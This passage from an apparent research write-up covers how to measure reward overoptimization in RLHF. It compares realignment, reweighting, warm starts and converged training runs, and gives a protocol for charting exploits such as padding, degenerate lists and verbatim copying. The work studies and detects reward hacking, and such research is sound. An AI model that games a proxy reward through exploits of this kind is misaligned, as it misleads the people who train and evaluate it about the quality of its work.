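This is only an approximation, because the right probability for an answer's opening depends on everything that could follow it. For example, suppose the reference policy starts half its answers with a plain sentence and half with a list. One list in a hundred degenerates into repeated items and gets a proxy score of 3. All other answers score 0. The table gives the degenerate lists' share of all answers when a policy trained perfectly at one beta is used to approximate the policy at another.

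| Trained at | Imitating | True share | Token-by-token share |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 (λ = 2) | 67% | 47% |
| beta = 0.5 | beta = 1 (λ = 0.5) | 9.2% | 11.7% |

When λ is above 1, the method gives too little weight to openings that only occasionally lead to a very high score. Extrapolating to smaller betas therefore tends to understate rare exploits that follow ordinary openings. Interpolating towards the reference policy overstates them, but here by much less.

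### How closely realignment matches retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained models at the betas they had imitated. Their first test used a reward based only on length, which gave a summary 0 if its length fell between 40 and 50 and −1 otherwise. They trained a small model with PPO at a beta of 0.1. Across the values of λ, the realigned and retrained models received similar rewards and produced summaries of similar lengths. A stronger language model rated both sets of summaries lower as the length reward rose, so in this simple case realignment reproduced a declining gold curve.

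The second test used a reward model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Starting from one policy trained at a beta of 0.1, they approximated policies trained at betas from 0.2 down to 0.01 and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at a λ of 10. With both methods, the original beta of 0.1 turned out to be too strong.

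Liu, Guo and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair the higher average log-probability per token. On this finer measure, the realigned and retrained models scored similarly at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Two policies can therefore have similar win rates but assign different probabilities to the same text, so similar win rates are weak evidence that the policies share the same exploits.

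They also realigned a PaLM 2 policy trained to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without inventing content. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. The copying is plausibly an exploit, because copied text contains nothing invented. The stray characters may be an artefact of mixing logits, since no reward obviously favours them. Scoring the outputs with the proxy helps to tell the two apart, because an exploit scores well and an artefact usually doesn't.

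Realignment saves training but doubles the time and memory of sampling, since both models must run for every token. Averaging the two models' weights avoids the extra time and memory but performed worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using realignment to find promising betas, then retraining only at those. They used it to pick a beta of 0.2 for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model originally trained at 0.1. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, against 7.37 for the original.

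### The version for image generators

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *DeRaDiff* to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and the geometric mixture of two normal distributions is also normal, so each mixed step has an exact formula. If the variances are equal, the new mean is (1 − λ) × reference mean + λ × trained mean. The same difficulty remains, because mixing every step correctly doesn't give the correct mixture of whole images.

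They trained SDXL, an image generator, at six betas between 500 and 10,000 (image rewards have a very different scale) and compared realigned and retrained versions on 500 prompts. The table shows the average score from PickScore, a model of human preferences, when they used the policy trained at a beta of 2,000 to approximate the others.

| Beta | Retrained | Realigned from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
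| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 2,000 | 0.2313 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |

For interpolation, the average error across all the pairs Manujith and colleagues tested was 0.00036, or 0.15%. They describe the errors as extremely small, which is true relative to the average score. But the retrained scores from 1,000 to 10,000 span only 0.0006, so the average interpolation error is more than half of the variation a chart would need to show.

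Extrapolation also changed the shape of the curve. The retrained models held their quality down to a beta of 1,000 and declined only at 500, while the realigned ones were already declining at 1,000. Between 2,000 and 500, the realigned score fell by 0.0070 and the retrained score by 0.0040. Realignment therefore placed the start of the decline at too high a beta and made the decline look nearly twice as deep. In the list example, realignment understated the exploit, so the error can go either way.

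The policy trained at a beta of 500 imitated weaker optimization well. Manujith and colleagues show pairs of images in which realigning it to a beta of 2,000 largely restored the detail and style it had lost. This suggests training at the smallest beta of interest and interpolating back, although that run is also the slowest to converge. Each beta took them about 336 GPU-hours, so a grid of eight would take about 2,688, and realigning from one run would save seven-eighths of that.

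Realignment can't correct a run that stopped too soon, because it amplifies changes that training has already made. In the three-answer example, the run that stalled on a false plateau at 1/beta = 3 had hardly changed the degenerate string's probability. Realigning that policy to 1/beta = 4 gives the string a probability of about 0.01%, when the true figure is 72%.

### Reweighting answers from the reference policy

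A chart of tilted policies needs no trained policy at all if the KL is low enough. The experimenter draws many answers per prompt from pi_0, scores each once with the proxy and gold models, and gives answer i the weight

exp(r_i / beta) / (sum of exp(r_j / beta) over all the answers drawn)

The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the converged policy's gold reward. Changing beta only changes the weights, so one pool of answers is enough to estimate every point of the sweep.

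The number of answers limits how far the chart can go. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. On a logarithmic scale the change from too few to enough is abrupt. The method therefore fails once KL exceeds the logarithm of the number of samples:

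| KL of the converged policy, in nats | Answers needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 |
| 9 | about 8,100 |
| 20 | about 490 million |
| 100 | about 3 × 10^43 |

One of the summarization studies described earlier found that gold reward peaked at about 100 nats, far beyond what any pool of samples can reach. The compute needed for best-of-n sampling also grows exponentially with KL. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 answers, about 8.4 nats, for lack of compute. At their rate of compute per answer, reaching 20 nats would take roughly 74 million GPU-hours.

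Sampling more than exp(KL) answers doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the rule assumes that the log-ratio between the two distributions stays close to its average. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the rule to rare events, notes that a KL-based analysis dampens the influence of rare, large weights, and that an estimator can have infinite mean squared error even when KL is finite. Even when the log-ratio is steady, the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of answers, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

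The three-answer example badly violates the assumption. At 1/beta = 3 the converged policy has a KL of 2.27 nats, so by the rule about ten answers should be enough. But the degenerate string makes up 22% of that policy's answers and only one in 10,000 of pi_0's, so a pool of 8,192 answers misses it 44% of the time. The estimate is then 69% padding with a gold reward of 0.69, the same false plateau that the stalled training run produced. Averaging over many similar prompts would bring the string's estimated share to about 18%, but the average gold reward would be about 0.03, when the true value is −0.11.

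### What the largest reweighting study found

Aouad and colleagues used reweighting to study how the amount of preference data limits the gains from optimization. They took 1,000 English prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, and they trained the proxies on the resulting 300,000 comparisons.

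They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, just over a million in total. At Coste and colleagues' rate, a pool of that size would take about 59 GPU-hours, compared with an average of 49 for each of Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter training runs. The much larger gold model would raise the figure.

Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward over the reference policy is at most

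σ × square root of ( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Suppose σ is 1, p is one in a thousand and M is 300,000. The logarithm is then 6.4, and the gain can't exceed about 3.6 however far the policy drifts. More KL than 6.4 nats raises the risk of overoptimization without raising the ceiling. A hundred times more data would raise the useful budget by only about 4.6 nats.

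They tested how this law depends on data by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the peak gold reward reached with each one. The peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. This fit explained 94.7% to 99.1% of the variation for the tilted policies, depending on proxy size and label noise, and 95.1% to 99.2% for best-of-n. With the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than those percentages suggest.

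The agreement between tilting and best-of-n doesn't show that trained policies would give the same curve, because Aouad and colleagues computed both from the same pool of reference answers. They leave training a policy to future work. The pool also limits the measured KL to log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when all the weight is on a single answer. If p were close to 1, the law would put the useful budget at about 13 nats, so the chart would end before the peak.

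An experimenter with a partly trained policy pi can extend the range by reweighting that policy's answers, with weights proportional to pi_0(y) × exp(r/beta) / pi(y). The number of answers needed then depends on the target's KL from pi. If the target is 20 nats from pi_0 but only 7 from pi, about 1,100 answers per prompt may be enough instead of 490 million. However, pi's answers include fewer examples of any exploit that training has made rarer. In the three-answer example, the checkpoint that pads almost every time gives the string about once in 50,000 answers, so its samples are a poorer source for that exploit than the reference policy's.

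### Warm starts

A warm-started sweep runs all the betas in one sequence. The developer trains at the largest beta until the policy converges, saves the policy, then lowers beta and continues training from there. Developers already change beta during training, often to hold KL near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, but in a sweep the policy has to converge at each value before the next reduction.

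Warm-starting reduces the total number of training steps by only about a third. On the grid of eight betas, each beta is about two-thirds of the one before, so a warm-started run begins with about 62% of the tilt it needs. It still takes about 2/beta to finish, compared with 3/beta for a run that starts from pi_0. Over three seeds, the whole grid takes about 17,000 steps instead of 25,000. The warm-started sequence also takes longer to finish because its stages must run one after another. It needs 5,700 steps end to end for each seed, while separate runs could all finish in 3,000 if run in parallel.

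Warm starts also make each point depend on the path to it. If an early stage settles on padding, the next stage starts from a policy that rarely samples anything else. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, lowering beta in stages gave more gold reward than a fixed beta at the same KL, so a warm-started chart could make the proxy look safer than separate runs would. Raising beta again at the end is a check that takes little extra compute. An ideal policy would retrace its curve, so any difference between the curves for falling and rising beta measures how much the path matters.

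The checkpoints of an unpenalized run can also serve as starting points for penalized runs. The developer picks the checkpoint whose KL is closest to where training with a given beta should settle, then switches the penalty on. If the checkpoints were tilted policies, the right one would already be at the optimum for that beta and would not move. In practice the policy will probably move, and how far it moves shows how much the two methods differ at that point. This takes less compute than a full sweep, but a policy may also fail to move simply because it has never sampled a rare exploit.

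### One policy for every beta

In principle, a single network could learn the whole sweep. For each training example, the developer picks a beta at random, gives it to the policy as an extra input (such as a number in the prompt), and uses it to weight the KL penalty in the reward. After training, setting the input to each of the eight values gives eight policies from one run.

There seems to be no published test of such a policy against separately trained runs, so its accuracy is unknown. The number of training steps it needs should depend on how much of what the network learns at one beta transfers to the others. With full transfer, it needs about as many steps as the slowest single run, which is 3,000 per seed in the example. With no transfer, each beta needs its own data, and the total is again about 8,300.

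Sharing weights could also distort the chart. A network's outputs tend to vary smoothly with its inputs, so it may turn an abrupt onset between two betas into a gradual rise. Exploits learned at a small beta could carry over to answers at a large one, so the chart would show them starting at a larger beta than they should. The same carryover might help find a rare exploit that a separate run at the large beta would need far longer to sample. Training separate policies at two or three of the betas would show how serious the distortion is.

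### Which shortcuts can find a new exploit?

Reweighting generates no new answers, so it can't reveal an exploit that is missing from the pool. It can still rank the exploits in the pool by when a converged policy would adopt them, which makes it a useful low-compute first check before any training.

Decoding-time realignment generates new answers, which can include kinds that pi_0 almost never gives. But it can find only answers that training has begun to make more likely, so it is limited by how far that one run explored. Warm starts and a policy conditioned on beta keep sampling and learning while the penalty is weak, so either could find an exploit that had not been seen at the start, provided it samples that exploit at least once.

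| Shortcut | Policy training needed | Can it show exploits absent from reference samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting reference answers | None | No |
| Decoding-time realignment | One run at one beta | Only those the trained policy already favours |
| Warm starts | One long run through all the betas | Yes, if training samples them |
| Policy conditioned on beta | One run over mixed betas | Yes, if training samples them |

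Simulating the runs takes even less compute when there are many recipes to compare. The ten small runs behind Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. They also had to sample 1,024 answers from the larger model for each of 992 problems before training it, but each simulation then took negligible CPU time. SimHack has no term for the KL penalty, so it can't yet replace a sweep. It also relies on a detector written for a known loophole, so it would have no category for a different exploit that the larger model developed.

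## How should a study be designed so that its chart can be trusted?

The two methods chart different policies, so the right one depends on which policy the developer intends to use.

| Purpose | Chart to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to stop one's own run | Checkpoints of that run | The developer will deploy one of those checkpoints |
| Comparing reward models | Unpenalized trajectories, several per reward model | They need no beta, and a long enough run passes through its own peak |
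| Finding exploits | Both, plus reweighted answers from pi_0 | Each method can miss exploits that the other reaches |
| Estimating what an optimum at a given beta would do | Runs trained to convergence at that beta | A checkpoint at the same KL may be a different policy |

The effect of beta depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, so an experimenter who uses a sweep to compare reward models has to put the proxies on one scale before training. Without a penalty, the scale probably makes no difference because, as Gao and colleagues point out, Adam's updates don't depend on the scale of the loss. The experimenter should also compare the proxies at matched KL, since policies move at different speeds against different proxies. If the developer plans to deploy a converged policy, the best two or three proxies still need converged runs.

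Extra runs help more than extra checkpoints for finding exploits, because extra checkpoints from a run that never sampled an exploit can't reveal it. If each run has a 40% chance of ever sampling a rare exploit, the chance that all of them miss it is 22% with three runs and 2% with eight.

### A protocol that combines the two

A full sweep uses much of its compute at KL values where the two methods may well agree. The protocol below starts with one long run, then trains policies to convergence only where the results could change the answer.

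1. Freeze the proxy. Split the test prompts into one set for choosing policies and another for reporting scores, and write down each exploit's threshold before training.
2. Train one policy with beta at zero until its gold reward is well below its peak. Save a checkpoint each time KL rises by a set amount, such as half a nat.
3. Pick three or four betas, so that one run should settle on the rise of the gold curve, one near the peak and the rest on the decline.
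4. Train a separate run from pi_0 at each beta, with a constant learning rate, until KL and penalized reward are both flat. Then train for as long again and check that the point on the chart hasn't moved.
5. Plot proxy and gold reward against KL for every policy, with different marks for checkpoints and converged policies.
6. Compare the proxy curves, as the first test of whether the methods agree.
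7. At each converged policy's KL, read its answers beside those of the nearest checkpoint, on the same prompts and without knowing which policy wrote which.
8. Add betas only where the curves or the answers differ.

The long run gives a first guess at the betas in step 3, because the slope of the ideal proxy–KL curve equals beta. If the run's proxy reward is 0.25 times the square root of KL, for example, the betas to try for KLs of 5, 20, 45 and 80 nats are 0.056, 0.028, 0.019 and 0.014. Real runs will settle at somewhat different KLs, since an unpenalized run may not lie on the ideal curve. The proxy scores must also be on the scale used to train the policy.

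Step 6 uses the proxy because a gap in proxy reward at matched KL proves that the policies differ, and because proxy scores are easy to collect in the large numbers needed to detect small gaps. At a slope of 0.028, a checkpoint half a nat from the tilted policy falls only 0.014 short of it in proxy reward. If proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, the experimenter needs about 40,000 answers from each policy to make that gap two standard errors wide.

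If the proxy curves differ, the trajectory can't represent converged policies at those KLs, even where the gold curves overlap. If the proxy curves coincide, the answers still need reading, because a rare exploit can lower gold reward a lot while barely changing the proxy average. Someone who reads 300 answers and finds no case of an exploit can be about 95% confident that it occurs in less than 1% of answers.

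If the two policies match at a beta of 0.028 but differ at 0.019, the next run should use a beta of about 0.023. If they match at all four betas, the trajectory is a reasonable substitute for the sweep over that range of KL, with that proxy and those optimizer settings. There may still be exploits that neither method sampled.

Repeated runs at one beta will settle at slightly different KLs, which makes them awkward to compare at matched KL. A controller that holds KL near a target avoids this. With the settings given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, beta changes by at most 2% per update, and runs with different seeds end at the same KL. The controller is less suitable for studying the effect of a particular beta, because each seed may finish with a different one.

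### Measuring KL

Experimenters usually estimate KL by averaging the log-ratio over sampled answers. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative, which is impossible for the true KL. In the padding example, the policy that pads half the time has a KL of 0.51 nats. Each padded answer contributes a log-ratio of 1.61 and each concise one −0.59, so a sample of four answers gives a negative estimate if at most one is padded, which has a probability of 5/16.

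Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log-ratio, a common substitute for the plain KL estimate. It comes from Schulman (2020), who tested it on pairs of bell curves in *Approximating KL Divergence*. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, its bias was 0.2% and its spread was about a fourteenth of the plain estimate's. At 0.5 nats, the bias was 25%. For bell curves of equal width, the bias as a fraction of the true value is half the KL, so at 20 nats the formula gives 220. It works well for checking how far one PPO update has moved the policy, but badly for the horizontal axis of an overoptimization chart.

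Schulman prefers a third formula, which adds (pi_0(y) / pi(y)) − 1 to each log-ratio. It is unbiased in theory and never negative. But when it is applied to whole answers at a KL of 20 nats, the estimate will come out about one nat low, because the added ratio is close to zero for practically every sampled answer and averages 1 only through answers too rare to appear. Amini and colleagues found that the formula's variance can be unbounded.

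The plain estimate's relative noise shrinks as KL grows. In the bell-curve example, the standard deviation for a single answer is 20 times the true KL at 0.005 nats, twice the true KL at 0.5, and a third of it at 20. With 256 answers, the standard error at 20 nats is 0.4 nats. Language models may be noisier, but the plain average is the safer default at high KL, the part of the chart that matters most.

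Amini and colleagues also offer a better estimator. At each position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact KL between the two models' distributions over the next token, then adds these values up along the answer. The only remaining randomness comes from the text the policy sampled before each position. The estimate is unbiased, its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's, and it needs no extra computation.

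All of these estimates assume that the answers are sampled from the policy being measured. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the formula no longer estimates KL on tokens from any other source. Evaluation settings often break this assumption. For example, Coste and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 for generating answers but 1.0 for PPO training. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then discards the rest. If each answer is a single token and the policy pads nine times in ten, a top-p of 0.9 leaves only padded answers. Their average log-ratio is 2.20, but the policy's KL is 1.76.

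The average KL over prompts can hide a few prompts that have drifted very far, and no estimator can fix this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 prompts have drifted by 2 nats and the other 20 by 150 nats. The average is 5 nats, though no prompt has drifted by that amount. A sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing none of the extreme ones, in which case its average is 2 nats. The standard error of a 100-prompt average is about 2 nats. Using the same prompts for every policy makes the policies comparable, but it can also leave out the extreme prompts every time. Reporting the median and the 99th percentile across prompts beside the average would expose the problem if the prompt set is large enough.

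### Dating an onset

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can locate an onset. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count. With that growth, 100 checkpoints saved at regular steps up to 100 nats would be 0.2 nats apart near 1 nat, 1 nat apart near 25 and 1.8 nats apart near 81. Saving a checkpoint each time KL rises by a fixed amount keeps the gaps even, unless the policy jumps. If the experimenter also saves the optimizer's state, they can rerun the stretch around a jump and save checkpoints more often, though the rerun may not match the original exactly.

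The converged runs give a much coarser estimate of the KL at which an exploit appears. The four suggested betas should give points near 5, 20, 45 and 80 nats, so if two exploits both appear between 5 and 20, their order is unknown. To compare their order with the trajectory's, the experimenter has to add a run with a beta between the two that gave those points.

Counting noise also makes onsets look early. Suppose an exploit's true share is 0.5%, the threshold is 1%, and each checkpoint gets 500 graded answers. Each checkpoint then has an 11% chance of reaching the threshold, which takes at least five answers that show the exploit. Over ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one reaches it is 68%, so most charts would date the onset too early. Requiring two neighbouring checkpoints to reach the threshold cuts that chance to about 10%.

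### The best point looks better than it is

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest gold score partly selects for luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints near a flat peak are equally good, and each one's win rate comes from 500 judged prompts. The standard error is then 2.2 points, and the best of the 20 will look about 4.2 points better than it is. If the checkpoints are judged on the same prompts, they share some of their noise and the inflation is smaller.

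This distorts comparisons between the two methods. The best of four equally good converged policies would look only 2.3 points better than it is, so the trajectory's peak appears higher than the sweep's just because the trajectory has more policies to choose from. The second set of prompts in step 1 solves this, since the experimenter chooses the best policy on one set and reports its score on the other.

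Choosing a beta has the same problem, but luck plays a larger part. Coste and colleagues picked the penalty with the best final performance for each method, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* picked hyperparameters by gold win rate. If six betas are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the six runs is expected to score 6.3 points above the true average. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the run itself was lucky. The experimenter has to rerun the chosen beta with new seeds. Someone who will deploy that exact policy can skip the reruns, because a policy from a lucky run really is better.

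### Error bars belong to runs

Checkpoints from one run share a proxy, a starting policy and most of their training history, so they tend to be good or bad together. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between run averages and 2 points between checkpoints within a run. Twenty checkpoints from one run then give about as much information about the training recipe as 1.2 independent policies would.

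Here is an invented comparison at 20 nats. The experimenter trains one unpenalized run and one converged run against each of three proxies, and measures each run's win rate 20 times near that KL. The 20 measurements scatter by 2 points around these averages:

| Proxy | Unpenalized run | Converged run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% |
| B | 54% | 51% |
| C | 58% | 54% |

The unpenalized runs are 3 points better on average. Treating all 120 measurements as independent gives a standard error of 0.64 for that difference, so it looks nearly five standard errors from zero. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard error of 2.9, so the difference is about one standard error, too small to show that the unpenalized runs are better.

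Pairing the runs by proxy is a valid way to recover most of the lost precision. The differences within each proxy are 2, 3 and 4 points, with a standard error of 0.58 and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Most of the variation in this example comes from differences between proxies, which pairing removes. Training both kinds of run against each of several proxies is therefore a better use of compute than repeating both against one.

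Published studies have used few seeds. Gao and colleagues don't report how many they used for their reinforcement learning runs. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds in their main comparison and, because they saw little variance, only one elsewhere. Their single-proxy results do average over five proxies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* apparently used one run per penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeated many of its settings three times, with a new reference policy, preference data, proxy and trained policy each time. For the uncorrected method, the standard deviation across repeats ranged from 2.3 to 6.5 points over six combinations of model and task.

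With a standard deviation of 5 points and eight unpaired runs per method, a 5-point difference between methods is only two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 16 runs per method. Few teams have the budget for that many, which is another reason to pair the runs and concentrate them at one or two KLs.

To support a claim about "reward models of this size", a study should repeat the whole procedure with new random draws, including training a new proxy reward model each time, to capture all the variation. Repeats that change only the PPO seed measure how much training varies against one particular proxy.

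### One curve through several runs

Fitting a single scaling law to all the points can hide the difference the study was designed to detect. Suppose the trajectory follows Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward with the values used earlier, a = 0.25 and b = 0.1, while converged policies follow it with a = 0.25 and b = 0.125. The trajectory then reaches a peak gold reward of 0.45 at a KL of 20 nats, and the converged policies reach a peak of 0.34 at 7.4 nats.

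If a study pools 20 checkpoints, evenly spaced in the square root of KL up to 100 nats, with converged policies at 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, the best single fit has a = 0.229 and b = 0.091. It peaks at 0.42 at 21 nats, close to the trajectory's peak, because the checkpoints outnumber the converged policies 20 to four. At 25 nats it predicts a gold reward of 0.42 for a converged policy, but the actual value is 0.24. With noisy data, the four low points from the converged policies would be mistaken for scatter.

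Sorting the pooled fit's errors by method shows that the checkpoints and the converged policies follow different curves. Eighteen of the 20 checkpoints lie above the pooled curve, and all four converged policies lie below it. Smoothing can hide the same kind of difference. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* drew its frontier with Gaussian smoothing across final policies from different runs, which blurs together any that lie on different curves.

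Predicting new data tests a formula more strictly than fitting existing data does. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest. For best-of-n sampling, they chose the formula before collecting any data beyond 6 nats. An experimenter following the protocol can similarly fit the trajectory alone, write down the gold reward the fit predicts at each converged policy's KL, and only then score those policies.

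### What to report

- Which points are checkpoints and which are converged policies, with the extra training that tested convergence.
- Proxy and gold reward against KL for every run, before any smoothing or pooled fit.
- The KL formula, the number of prompts and answers, the sampling settings, and the median and 99th percentile across prompts.
- The number of runs, what each seed redraws, and intervals computed over runs.
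- How the experimenter chose the best checkpoint and beta, and whether the reported scores come from new prompts or new runs.
- Each exploit's threshold, the KLs of the checkpoints on either side of its onset, and how many answers someone read at matched KL.
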